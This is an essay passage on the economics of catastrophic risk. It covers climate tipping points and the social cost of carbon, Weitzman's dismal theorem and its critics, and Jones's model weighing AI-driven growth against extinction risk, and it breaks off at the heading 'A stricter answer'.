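Suppose a fish stock s, measured as a share of the most the sea can hold, grows by s(1 − s) a year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Without risk, the best stock is 47.5 percent. If the fish face a 5 percent chance each year of dying out whatever the owner does, the rule becomes G′(s) = r + λ, where G is growth, r is the discount rate and λ is the annual risk. The best stock then falls to 45 percent. A fish left in the sea may not be there next year, so the owner has more reason to catch it now. Landowners who face a risk of forest fire have the same reason to fell their timber early.

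An owner who can affect the chance of a collapse also has a reason to hold back. If the yearly hazard falls steadily from 10 percent in an empty sea to zero in a full one, the best stock is 59 percent, compared with 47.5 percent if there were no risk. If the hazard falls only from 5.5 to 4.5 percent, the best stock is 46 percent, slightly below the no-risk level. Whether the risk raises or lowers the best stock therefore depends on how much restraint reduces the hazard.

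A shift that only slows growth gives the owner no reason to fish faster, because the fish will still be there afterwards and the owner can adjust the catch then. If the owner can't affect the chance of a shift, the best stock therefore stays at 47.5 percent. If that chance falls from 10 percent to zero as the sea fills with fish, and a shift would cut the sea's capacity by a quarter, the best stock rises to 50 percent.

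Polasky and colleagues place climate in the last of these cases, because emissions affect the chance of a shift, and a shift changes how the climate behaves without destroying everything at once. They conclude that the possibility of tipping should lower emissions now. That seems right for the tipping elements in the scientific literature. But people who believed total catastrophe was coming whatever they did would have a reason to emit more.

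Polasky and colleagues' result for a shift that nobody can affect depends on their assumption that the owner cares only about the total value of the catch and doesn't mind an irregular income. With a curved utility function, people want to cushion a fall in consumption before it comes. De Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, study a sudden loss of productivity that becomes more likely as the world warms. In their model, the best response is to save more in advance and levy a carbon tax in proportion to the marginal hazard, which is the amount by which a little more warming raises the chance of the loss. The tax lowers the risk, which reduces the need to save. Fillon, Guivarch and Taconet, in *Optimal climate policy under tipping risk and temporal risk aversion*, also model an irreversible loss of productivity, and find that policy should be stricter when people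 are averse to risk about their total lifetime welfare. De Zeeuw and Zemel (2011), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, find that uncertainty calls for prudence, and trace the ambiguous results of similar models to the way those models represent damage.

Lemoine and Traeger's formula covers all of these cases. Let V₀ be the value of the future if the climate doesn't tip in the coming period and V₁ its value if it does. The future cost of emitting one more tonne is then

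(1 − h) × (harm to V₀) + h × (harm to V₁) + (increase in h) × (V₀ − V₁),

discounted to the present. A model without tipping points has only the harm to V₀. The middle term matters when emissions do more harm, or less, in a world that has tipped. It can even encourage recklessness. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted country that expects its creditors to write off part of its debt after a crisis, which makes extra borrowing cheaper beforehand. The last term is the one that favours caution. It is large if an extra tonne raises the chance of tipping by a lot or if tipping is very costly, and it vanishes if nobody can affect the chance.

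### What tipping does to the social cost of carbon

Lemoine and Traeger estimated how a possible tipping point changes the best climate policy by adding one at a time to their version of DICE. One type strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming, so that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of the standard 3°C. The other type weakens the oceans and forests that absorb carbon dioxide, so that the gas leaves the air 25, 50 or 75 percent more slowly. Without tipping points, the best carbon tax for 2015 was about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The strongest feedback raised it to $13.50 and the strongest loss of carbon absorption to $14, an increase of around 40 percent. Peak warming fell from 3.3°C to 2.8°C and 3.0°C respectively.

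Even the cautious policy carries a high risk of tipping. Lemoine and Traeger assume the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between about 0.7°C of warming, the level in 2005, and 4.27°C. Warming to 2.8°C then carries a 58 percent chance of tipping, and warming to 3.3°C a 73 percent chance. The planner accepts this risk because tipping in this model is expensive but bearable.

The assumed range of thresholds matters about as much as the type of tipping. With an upper limit of 3°C, the strongest tipping points raise the tax to as much as $16.50, but the tax falls back towards $10 as the limit rises towards 9°C. If uncertainty grows because the threshold might be much higher than people thought, the best tax falls, since warming is less likely to cross it. Lemoine and Traeger also made their planner averse to ambiguity, meaning extra averse to risks whose probabilities are themselves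 guesses. Even extreme ambiguity aversion raised the 2015 tax by only 6 percent.

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, used a state hazard, in which the chance of tipping rises with temperature. They calculated the social cost of carbon for 2,430 combinations of assumptions about tipping, chosen to reflect the range of scientific opinion. Every combination gave a higher social cost than the same model without tipping. The most pessimistic assumptions about tipping gave $568 per tonne of carbon (about $155 per tonne of carbon dioxide), and stronger risk aversion raised this to $817 (about $223 per tonne of carbon dioxide).

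Each of these models includes one tipping point, but one tipping point may set off another. In a conference draft, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) combined three types, which weaken the absorption of carbon, strengthen warming and reduce economic output. Either of the first two leads to more warming, which makes the remaining tipping points more likely. Timothy Lenton, the climate scientist behind the 2008 list of tipping elements, argued that such effects should change policy altogether. A study of tipping points that he co-wrote found the US government's estimate of the social cost of carbon too low, perhaps by several factors, according to Undark's *What's the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016). Lenton concluded that the world should be "doing everything we can as fast as we can, and then some more".

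The broadest estimate is much lower. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found 52 papers that modelled the economics of at least one tipping point. They thought that many of these relied on arbitrary assumptions, such as a fixed cut in world output, and that only 21 represented the underlying physics even in simplified form. They rebuilt the tipping components from this literature inside a single model that calculates damage country by country, and ran it 10,000 times with uncertain inputs. Eight tipping points together raised the average social cost of carbon from $52 to $65 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or by 24.5 percent. Taken one at a time, they had these effects:

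| Tipping point | Change in the social cost of carbon, percent |
|---|---|
| Release of methane frozen in the seabed | +13.1 |
| Carbon from thawing permafrost | +8.4 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9 |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8 |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3 |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1 |
| Atlantic circulation (AMOC) slowdown | −1.4 |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice and snow | −1.7 |

The separate effects also add up to 24.5 percent, so interactions made no difference to the total. Some links between tipping points raised the cost and others lowered it by as much. Counting only the six tipping points that do net harm, interactions added 1.3 percentage points. These results do not support the idea that known interactions multiply the damage, but they are not strong evidence against cascades either, because Dietz and colleagues left 12 of the 56 possible links out of the model.

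Results varied widely around the average. The median increase was 18.8 percent, but in one run out of two hundred the social cost more than doubled. When Dietz and colleagues allowed all their scenarios and assumptions to vary, the average increase rose to 42.8 percent, with a 95 percent range from −0.3 to +186 percent, and the social cost at least doubled in about a tenth of runs. Setting the curvature η at 2 instead of 1.5 raised the average increase to 58.2 percent but the median only to 22.0 percent, because a planner with high curvature gives great weight to a few very bad runs. Seabed methane makes the largest single contribution and the least certain one, ranging from 4.1 to 49.2 percent depending on how much gas escapes.

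In a letter to the same journal, *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2022) criticized these results. They objected in particular to the estimated losses, about 1 percent of world consumption at 3°C and 1.4 percent at 6°C, and to the treatment of harm outside the market economy, such as to ecosystems and health. Lenton had already told Inside Climate News, in *New Research Explores the Costs of Climate Tipping Points*, that the true cost could be much greater because most mainstream economic research ignores the disproportionate effects of extreme weather.

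Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answered that the curve shows only what tipping adds to the much larger ordinary damage from warming. They had left non-market harm out of most of their calculations because it is hard to estimate, and they said the critics' alternative figure seemed to treat all American environmental regulation in the 1990s as climate policy. They agreed that their numbers were probably too low. If warming slowed economic growth year after year, instead of reducing each year's output, their model would give a social cost almost a hundred times higher, though they think recent evidence is against such an effect on growth.

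The reply deals well with the curve but doesn't address the omissions. Dieback of the Amazon adds only 0.1 percent because the model counts only the carbon that the trees release and assigns no value to lost species or rainfall. Slowdown of the Atlantic circulation counts as a benefit because the model includes only its cooling effect, which spares some countries part of the warming. The figure of 24.5 percent is best treated as a floor. Critics have good reasons to think the true number is higher, but those reasons don't show how much higher, and the models with far larger estimates get them partly by assuming a large loss of output.

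*Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake* (Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo, 2025) adds one more effect of a weaker Atlantic circulation to Dietz and colleagues' model. The circulation carries carbon-rich water down from the surface, so when it weakens, the ocean absorbs less carbon dioxide and more stays in the air. Climate models project that it will weaken by 20 to 50 percent by 2100 if emissions follow a middle path. The extra carbon raises the social cost of carbon by 0.5 to 1.63 percent, which roughly cancels out the benefit from cooling. The estimate still leaves out changes in rainfall and sea level, and because it covers only gradual weakening, it gives little guidance on the cost of a collapse.

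All these premiums are small compared with the effect of discounting. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, a 2025 statistical analysis of published estimates, finds that raising the pure preference for the present by one percentage point lowers the social cost by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In Dietz and colleagues' main estimate, all eight tipping points together add $13 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

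### The economy after tipping

The premiums are modest partly because the economy continues after tipping in most of these models. After a crossing, Lemoine and Traeger's planner sets a new carbon tax and emissions path and goes on maximising welfare in a warmer world, so V₁ is only somewhat lower than V₀. In Dietz and colleagues' model, tipping reduces consumption by 1 percent at 3°C, which is about six months of growth for an economy growing at 2 percent a year.

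The exceptions include Cropper's model, in which utility drops to zero, and the fishery in which every fish dies. The mathematics doesn't require tipping to be survivable. In Lemoine and Traeger's formula, the term that favours caution is proportional to the loss from tipping, V₀ − V₁, so if that loss were ten times as large, each small increase in the chance of tipping would matter ten times as much. But if people can't affect the chance, the term is zero however large the loss is.

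## Can a small chance of extreme warming outweigh everything else?

In a tipping model, the planner multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, so a larger loss can make up for a smaller chance. Martin Weitzman considered an endless range of outcomes that become less likely as they get worse. In the 2009 paper that compared climate change with asteroids and engineered crops, Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions the losses grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so the expected loss is infinite. This result is called the dismal theorem.

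### The theorem step by step

The model has two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption after climate damage is C. It is easier to work with the logarithm, y = ln C. If y is 4, people are about 55 times richer than today, and if y is negative, they are poorer. With curvature η, an extra unit of consumption in the future is worth C^(−η), which is the same as e^(−ηy). Its average over all possible futures,

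E[e^(−ηy)],

is the expected marginal utility of consumption. After discounting, it measures how much people today should give up to provide one sure extra unit in the future.

Suppose that y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Then

E[e^(−ηy)] = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²).

With η = 2 and μ = 4, which corresponds to two centuries of growth at 2 percent, the extra unit is worth 0.0025 when s is 1, because the people who receive it will almost certainly be rich. It is worth 1 when s is 2 and about 22,000 when s is 3. The mean of y is the same in all three cases, and only its spread differs.

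Nobody knows the spread, so the planner has to learn it from a finite number of observations, n, which Weitzman likens to the findings of n scientific studies. Before seeing any data, the planner gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). A large k stands for strong prior knowledge and leaves very little weight on large values of s, but never none. Bayes' rule combines these weights with the data. The planner then averages the bell curves for all the values of s that remain possible, and gets a Student-t distribution,

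f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. Near the middle this looks almost exactly like a bell curve. Far from the middle, it falls only as a power of the distance, |y|^(−(n+k)), whereas a bell curve falls faster than exponentially. It has a fat tail.

To calculate expected marginal utility, we multiply these probabilities by e^(−ηy) and add up the results. As y goes towards minus infinity, the probability shrinks as a power while marginal utility grows exponentially, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the total is infinite. This happens for any η above zero, and Weitzman proves it for a wide class of distributions besides the normal.

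Averaging over s directly leads to the same conclusion. A one-in-a-million chance that s is 4 adds about 26,000 to the expected value in the example above. Larger values of s are even less likely, but they add more to the expected value.

### Why more data do not cure it

More observations make the probability fall as a higher power of y, but still only as a power. With η = 2 and leaving constants aside, the growth of marginal utility overtakes the fall in probability at about y = −36 when n + k = 20, and at about y = −650 when n + k = 200. More data move the problem to more extreme outcomes but don't remove it, because a finite sample contains few or no extreme events from which to learn how often they happen.

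The infinity comes from outcomes like y = −36, where consumption is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of today's level, or a few cents a year for all of humanity. Nobody could live on that, and an economist can reasonably ask whether a formula for the value of a dollar still means anything there.

Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, which he derives from the value of a statistical life. This is the extra consumption a person demands for accepting a small added risk of death, divided by that risk. Call it L, measured in years of consumption. The level of consumption that is as bad as death is then

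D = [1 + (η − 1)L]^(−1/(η−1)),

or 1/(1 + L) when η is 2. Studies of individual behaviour suggest that L is roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. The expected marginal utility is then finite, since nothing below the floor counts as worse than the floor itself.

But L in this model has to stand for the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, and no one has observed people trading that for consumption. Weitzman gives an example with L = 1,000 and a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. With η = 2, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. His equations imply that for any probability p the share is pL/(1 + pL), which gives the following results:

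| Value of life, L | Floor, share of today's consumption | Share given up if p = 0.5% | Share given up if p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 83% |

Only the product of p, the probability of losing civilisation, and L, its value, matters, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. Weitzman thought we could hope to know L to within a factor of ten at best. Enough data would bring the estimate of expected marginal utility to its true value for any fixed L, but however much data we have, the estimate grows without limit as L rises. The floor makes the estimate finite, but its size depends mostly on where the floor is.

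### Thin and fat tails of warming

The theorem is about consumption, and its application to climate depends on how hot the world might become. Scientists measure this by climate sensitivity, S, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. With feedbacks it is

S = 1.2 / (1 − g),

where g is the strength of the feedbacks. A g of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. Even if the uncertainty about g is symmetrical, the uncertainty about S therefore has a long upper tail.

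Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007, and estimated a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity, S, exceeds 7°C and a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 10°C. He then added 0.067 to the feedback factor, g, for the carbon that warming soils and wetlands would release. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded the result to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

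Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a thin-tailed normal distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto (power-law) distribution, giving both a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

| Climate sensitivity above | Thin tail (normal) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
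| 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 0.00000003% | 0.8% |

The two curves agree where there is evidence to check them. At 10°C the fat-tailed curve gives a probability 20,000 times higher, but at lower temperatures the thin-tailed curve can give the higher probability. If greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the thin-tailed curve would give a 29 percent chance of at least 5°C of warming, and the fat-tailed curve 25 percent. For at least 10°C, the thin-tailed curve would give 0.1 percent and the fat-tailed curve 3.2 percent.

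A fat tail of warming also doesn't by itself produce a fat tail of loss. In the version of DICE that Weitzman examined, 10°C of warming costs 19 percent of output. If that happened after two centuries of growth at 2 percent, people would be 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. With damage that mild, extreme warming hardly affects the model's result, however likely it is. Weitzman agreed that fat tails matter only if the damage curve is much steeper. He cited research on the limits of human tolerance for heat and humidity, which found that after 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would be fatal.

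### Nordhaus: the assumptions are too strong

William Nordhaus, who built DICE, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he illustrated the theorem with a building code for an earthquake zone. Suppose the authorities plan for the worst earthquake in a hundred years and forbid building within 100 metres of the fault. They then consider the worst in a thousand years, in ten thousand, and so on. Usually the safe distance levels off. Under the dismal theorem it would keep growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, and there would be no best policy.

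Nordhaus objected mainly to the utility function, which falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Under that function, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were 10⁻²⁰, or 10 to the power of minus a million. No society behaves like this, and he thought near-zero consumption should be extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that Nordhaus used the same utility function in all his models. If that function gives absurd answers for catastrophes, then the models' moderate answers also depend on how economists treat catastrophes. In the 2011 article, Weitzman called the infinity "a side show" and said the issue was robustness, because a planner can remove the infinity in many ways and each gives a different large number. The asteroid example shows that the theorem,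 taken literally, is not a sound guide to policy, but it doesn't help anyone choose among those numbers.

Nordhaus also questioned how fat the tails are. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c^a. Expected marginal utility is then finite as long as a is greater than η, so a fat tail makes it infinite only if curvature is also high enough. To estimate a, Nordhaus collected the falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found an a of about 4.2 for all falls of at least 15 percent, and about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70 percent. He concluded that if a is 3, η must be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to be infinite. This threshold is too high by one, because his condition applies to the density of the distribution and his estimates to the cumulative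 probability. With η at 2, expected marginal utility is finite on all his estimates, but with η at 3 it is infinite on the estimate for the worst collapses.

The data favour Nordhaus, but they come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world did not. Liberia's neighbours could still trade with it and send aid. A global collapse would have no outside help, so the distribution of global losses could have a fatter tail. Weitzman's model assumes a much fatter tail, because it puts the power law on the logarithm of consumption instead of on consumption itself.

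Finally, Nordhaus proposed a ceiling on climate sensitivity. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica show carbon dioxide and temperature rising and falling together over 400,000 years. Some of that link runs from temperature to carbon dioxide, so a simple statistical fit overstates how strongly the gas warms the planet and can serve as an upper bound. The fit gives about 11°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, and Nordhaus suggested cutting the distribution off at around 12°C. This ceiling rules out an infinite result in his version of the model. Weitzman replied that the loss at such temperatures is practically unbounded, and the heat-stress research suggests that 12°C of warming would still do severe harm.

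### Pindyck: a thin tail can justify more

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck accepted that the tail of warming might well be fat but argued that this would not settle much. His model assumes that warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so people lose 91 percent of consumption at 10°C. This is a far harsher assumption than in DICE. He compared a thin-tailed exponential distribution with a fat-tailed Pareto one, both of which give about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C. With η = 2, expected marginal utility is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one.

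He then capped marginal utility, arguing that it should become very large as consumption approaches zero, perhaps as large as the value of a life or a multiple of it, but not infinite. His formulas give the results below. Each row assumes that marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to the level shown.

| Consumption at which the cap applies, share of normal | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
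|---|---|---|
| 14% (6°C) | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 9% (10°C) | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 6% (15°C) | 13.0 | 17.1 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 13.0 | infinite |

If the cap applies early, the case for cutting emissions is stronger with a thin tail than with a fat one, because the thin tail puts more probability on moderately high warming. Pindyck concluded that a significant probability of a very bad outcome is enough to justify paying for insurance against climate catastrophe, even if we don't know whether the tail is fat.

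The lower rows, though, support Weitzman. When the cap moves from 9 percent of normal consumption to 0.1 percent, the fat-tailed answer rises more than twentyfold, while the thin-tailed one hardly changes. Pindyck suggests using a multiple of the value of a life, to allow for lost future generations, which would fall somewhere in those lower rows. He is right that fat tails don't automatically call for stricter policy, but as Weitzman argues, they make the answer depend on where the cap is set, and nobody knows the right value.

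Weitzman illustrated the point with a deliberately naive calculation. US estimates of the value of a statistical life are about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million, the chance of warming above 10°C would be about 1 in 20 under the fat-tailed curve. If such warming killed everyone, each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. He noted that accounting for the centuries before the harm occurred would lower this figure, and accounting for the loss of all humanity rather than one person would raise it, perhaps considerably.

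Pindyck had another argument against letting the climate tail dominate. Suppose there are twelve possible catastrophes, and people would give up 10 percent of GDP to avoid each if it were the only one. They cannot spend 120 percent of GDP, so they must give up less for each. The other dangers also give people a reason to give up more, because they make the future poorer on average and an extra loss more painful, but Pindyck expected the budget limit to matter more unless there are few catastrophes. A small chance of extreme warming can therefore outweigh ordinary climate damage without outweighing everything else. In an earlier paper, *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2009), Pindyck fitted thin-tailed distributions to the studies the IPCC had assembled. He found that people should generally give up less than 2 percent of consumption to limit warming, unless he assumed extreme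 values.

### The value of the next tonne

Nordhaus pointed out that the theorem leaves out policy. It gives the value of one certain extra unit of future consumption, but a government wants to know how much to spend on cutting emissions. As in the tipping models, a loss that nobody can prevent should not affect policy, even if it is infinite.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange developed this objection in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (2014). The best policy can be small even when the first step has infinite value at the margin. For example, suppose that future consumption will be the same as today's, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it will be zero. With η = 2, the expected loss is infinite, and so is the marginal value of starting to store consumption for the future. But once people have stored a little, the worst case is no longer zero, and the value of storing more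 falls very quickly. If they care equally about both dates, the best amount to store is 0.6 percent of consumption, or 2.9 percent if the chance of zero consumption is one in ten thousand.

The example assumes, however, that people can store consumption in a form that survives the catastrophe. Cutting emissions mainly makes the catastrophe less likely, and the benefit is the fall in probability multiplied by the whole loss, so the size of the loss matters again. The same calculation favours caution in the tipping models. Horowitz and Lange's objection therefore shows that the theorem doesn't require spending everything, but the worst case still affects the value of cutting the next tonne of emissions.

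The economist Antony Millner examined the objections together in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He thought that those about policy and the shape of the tail applied only to Weitzman's simplified model and could be answered by extending it. He accepted the objection to the utility function, which left the question of how a society should value a catastrophe. He argued that the usual welfare functions deal badly with disasters that change the number of people, and proposed one from population ethics that gives such disasters less weight. This supports Nordhaus and Pindyck's conclusion that the infinity is an artefact, but makes the disagreement about ethics rather than statistics.

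### Which possibilities should count?

Some philosophers interpret the whole dispute as being about which possibilities a decision-maker should count. Nordhaus leaves out climate sensitivities above 12°C, Pindyck stops distinguishing between outcomes beyond a certain loss, and Weitzman does the same below his floor. Expected utility theory provides a way to weigh the possibilities that are counted, but no rule for when one may be left out.

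Weitzman objected to economists treating small, imprecise probabilities as exactly zero. He also argued that someone who gives a 50 percent chance each to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one. If one adviser says a house needs fire insurance and another says it doesn't, the owner should favour buying it, because going without is the far worse mistake. But this reasoning favours whichever model is most alarming, as Nordhaus's asteroid example shows. Physical evidence, such as the ice-core bound, is a better reason for dropping a possibility than its small probability alone. For most extreme outcomes no such evidence exists, and people have to choose a cut-off that they can't fully defend.

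### How fat is the tail now?

Nordhaus had also criticised how Weitzman combined the 22 studies. Averaging their upper limits gives a weak study as much influence as a strong one. If the studies are at least partly independent, combining the underlying distributions gives a narrower result. Weitzman answered that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models, not repeated measurements of the same quantity, and that a 2 percent chance of exceeding 6.4°C would still disturb him.

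Later work has moved towards Nordhaus's position. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Steven Sherwood and colleagues, 2020) combined evidence from physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates, and gave a 90 percent range of 2.3 to 4.7°C, or 2.0 to 5.7°C under less favourable assumptions. The IPCC's sixth assessment report (2021) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a 90 percent range of 2 to 5°C. A power law with a median of 3°C and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5°C puts the chance of more than 10°C at about 0.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent in Weitzman's table. A normal curve with the same two values puts it at a few in a billion. The newer evidence lowers the estimated chance of extreme warming under either curve, but doesn't establish which curve is right.

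Research in 2025 mostly cast doubt on low estimates of climate sensitivity. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported in *Science* that climate models with a sensitivity below about 2.9°C could not reproduce the growth in the Earth's energy imbalance that satellites have measured since 2001. *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, by James Hansen and colleagues, estimated a sensitivity of 4.5 ± 0.5°C, which is well above the IPCC's best estimate and remains disputed. If Hansen is right, severe warming is much more likely than the IPCC estimates, but this is due to a higher central estimate, not a fatter tail.

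The IPCC's figure also leaves out slow feedbacks such as melting ice sheets and carbon from thawing ground, so it doesn't cover everything Weitzman worried about. These feedbacks would take a long time, as would extreme warming itself.

With the narrower range, the result depends even more on the damage curve. In Pindyck's model, expected marginal utility is finite without a cap if the exponent of the warming tail exceeds η. The exponent is 1.33 for Pindyck's own fat tail, about 3 for Weitzman's 2011 curve and about 4.5 for the power law fitted to the IPCC's range, so with η = 2 the last two give a finite result. With the exponential damage curve that Weitzman preferred, the result is infinite for all three, and no measurement of climate sensitivity could change that.

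## What becomes of the fat-tail argument when the loss is human extinction?

The term "fat-tailed" is often applied to AI risk and may fit some AI harms, but it describes extinction badly. Weitzman applied it to warming, which has a long range of possible outcomes, and his argument depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. Extinction is a single outcome at the end of the range, with a probability p and nothing beyond it. If survival has a finite value V, the expected loss is p × V, which is also finite. The thickness of the tail matters only because it affects p. Weitzman's own calculation gave much the same product once he set a minimum level of consumption.

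AI disasters short of extinction come in a range of sizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 70 percent. Suppose we treat the experts' figure as a forecast about deaths alone and assume a power law. If the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, 62 percent for at least 50 deaths becomes roughly 1 in 20,000 for 8 billion. If it is inversely proportional to the fourth root, the chance is roughly 1 in 200. Nobody knows the right exponent, and losing control of advanced AI would probably not be a bigger version of an accident that kills 50 people, so the tail of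 ordinary accidents is weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

### Growth against extinction

Climate models weigh a possible catastrophe against the cost of preventing it. With AI there may also be an enormous prize, because the technology that might kill everyone might also make the survivors rich. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a model of this trade-off, which a journal published in 2024. A planner chooses for how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a hazard λ of killing everyone. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the planner only has to find the T that gives the highest value of

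e^(−λT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT) and today's consumption is 1.

The utility function needs one change. With η above 1, the usual formula gives negative numbers, so if death counts as zero, being dead would be better than being alive. Jones adds a constant:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1 − η).

He sets ū from the value people place on their own safety. The usual US figure of $10 million for a statistical life comes to $250,000 for each of forty remaining years, while average consumption is about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. This ratio, v, rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them.

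Running the AI for one more year costs λ × v and gains g, both measured in years of consumption, so the planner carries on as long as

λ × v(c) < g.

Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year and tries hazards of 1 and 2 percent, which he calls "completely made up". The planner runs the AI only while the hazard times v is below the growth rate, and v starts at six. At 2 percent the product is 12 percent, so the planner never starts, whatever the curvature of utility, η. Starting is worthwhile only if the hazard is below about 1.7 percent a year. At 1 percent the planner runs the AI until v reaches ten, and how long that takes depends on η. With log utility (η = 1), v is ū + ln c, so ln c has to rise by 4 and consumption has to grow 55-fold. With η = 2, v is 7c − 1, and consumption only has to grow by 57 percent.

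| Curvature η | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

The planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity because log utility rises without limit as consumption grows. With η = 2, utility can never exceed 7, and people at today's average US consumption already have 6.

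The formula also predicts that rich and poor people will disagree about whether to use the AI. With η = 2, people who consume half the American average have a v of 2.5 and would start using the AI at any hazard below 4 percent a year. People who consume twice the average have a v of 13 and would refuse to use it at any hazard above 0.8 percent.

### An infinite prize, and longer lives

In Jones's second model, the planner takes the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-off chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

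| Curvature η | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With η = 2, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7. If people expected no growth without AI, infinite consumption would be worth a one-in-seven chance of extinction. But ordinary growth would bring about half of that gain anyway, in present value, so the acceptable risk is only one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

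With η at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. This reverses the dismal theorem, with an infinite gain in place of the infinite loss. Jones rules out the infinite loss by setting the value of death at zero, but the infinite gain disappears only if η is above 1. He finds the result unappealing, and it is a good reason not to use log utility for this question.

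The prospect of longer lives makes the planner accept a much higher risk of extinction, even when utility is highly curved. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, so the value of living longer doesn't shrink as people get richer. With his numbers, people discount the future at 1 percent a year and face a 1 percent chance of dying each year, for a combined rate of 2 percent. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 percent and makes a steady stream of wellbeing worth a third more. Even without extra growth, that would justify a 25 percent chance of extinction.

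If the planner also cares more about the distant future, the acceptable risk can fall or rise, depending on whether lives get longer. Jones lowers the discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which can be negative because he subtracts the birth rate. With η = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if they double in length.

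Whether this is a reason to take the risk depends on whether a one-in-four chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a quarter of humanity. In the model they are equally bad, because each person faces the same danger in both. Jones acknowledges that many people feel otherwise. If a quarter of humanity died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction. Anyone who values the continuation of humanity separately from the lives of people alive today should accept far less risk than the table suggests, even if AI would cure most diseases.

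### A stricter answer

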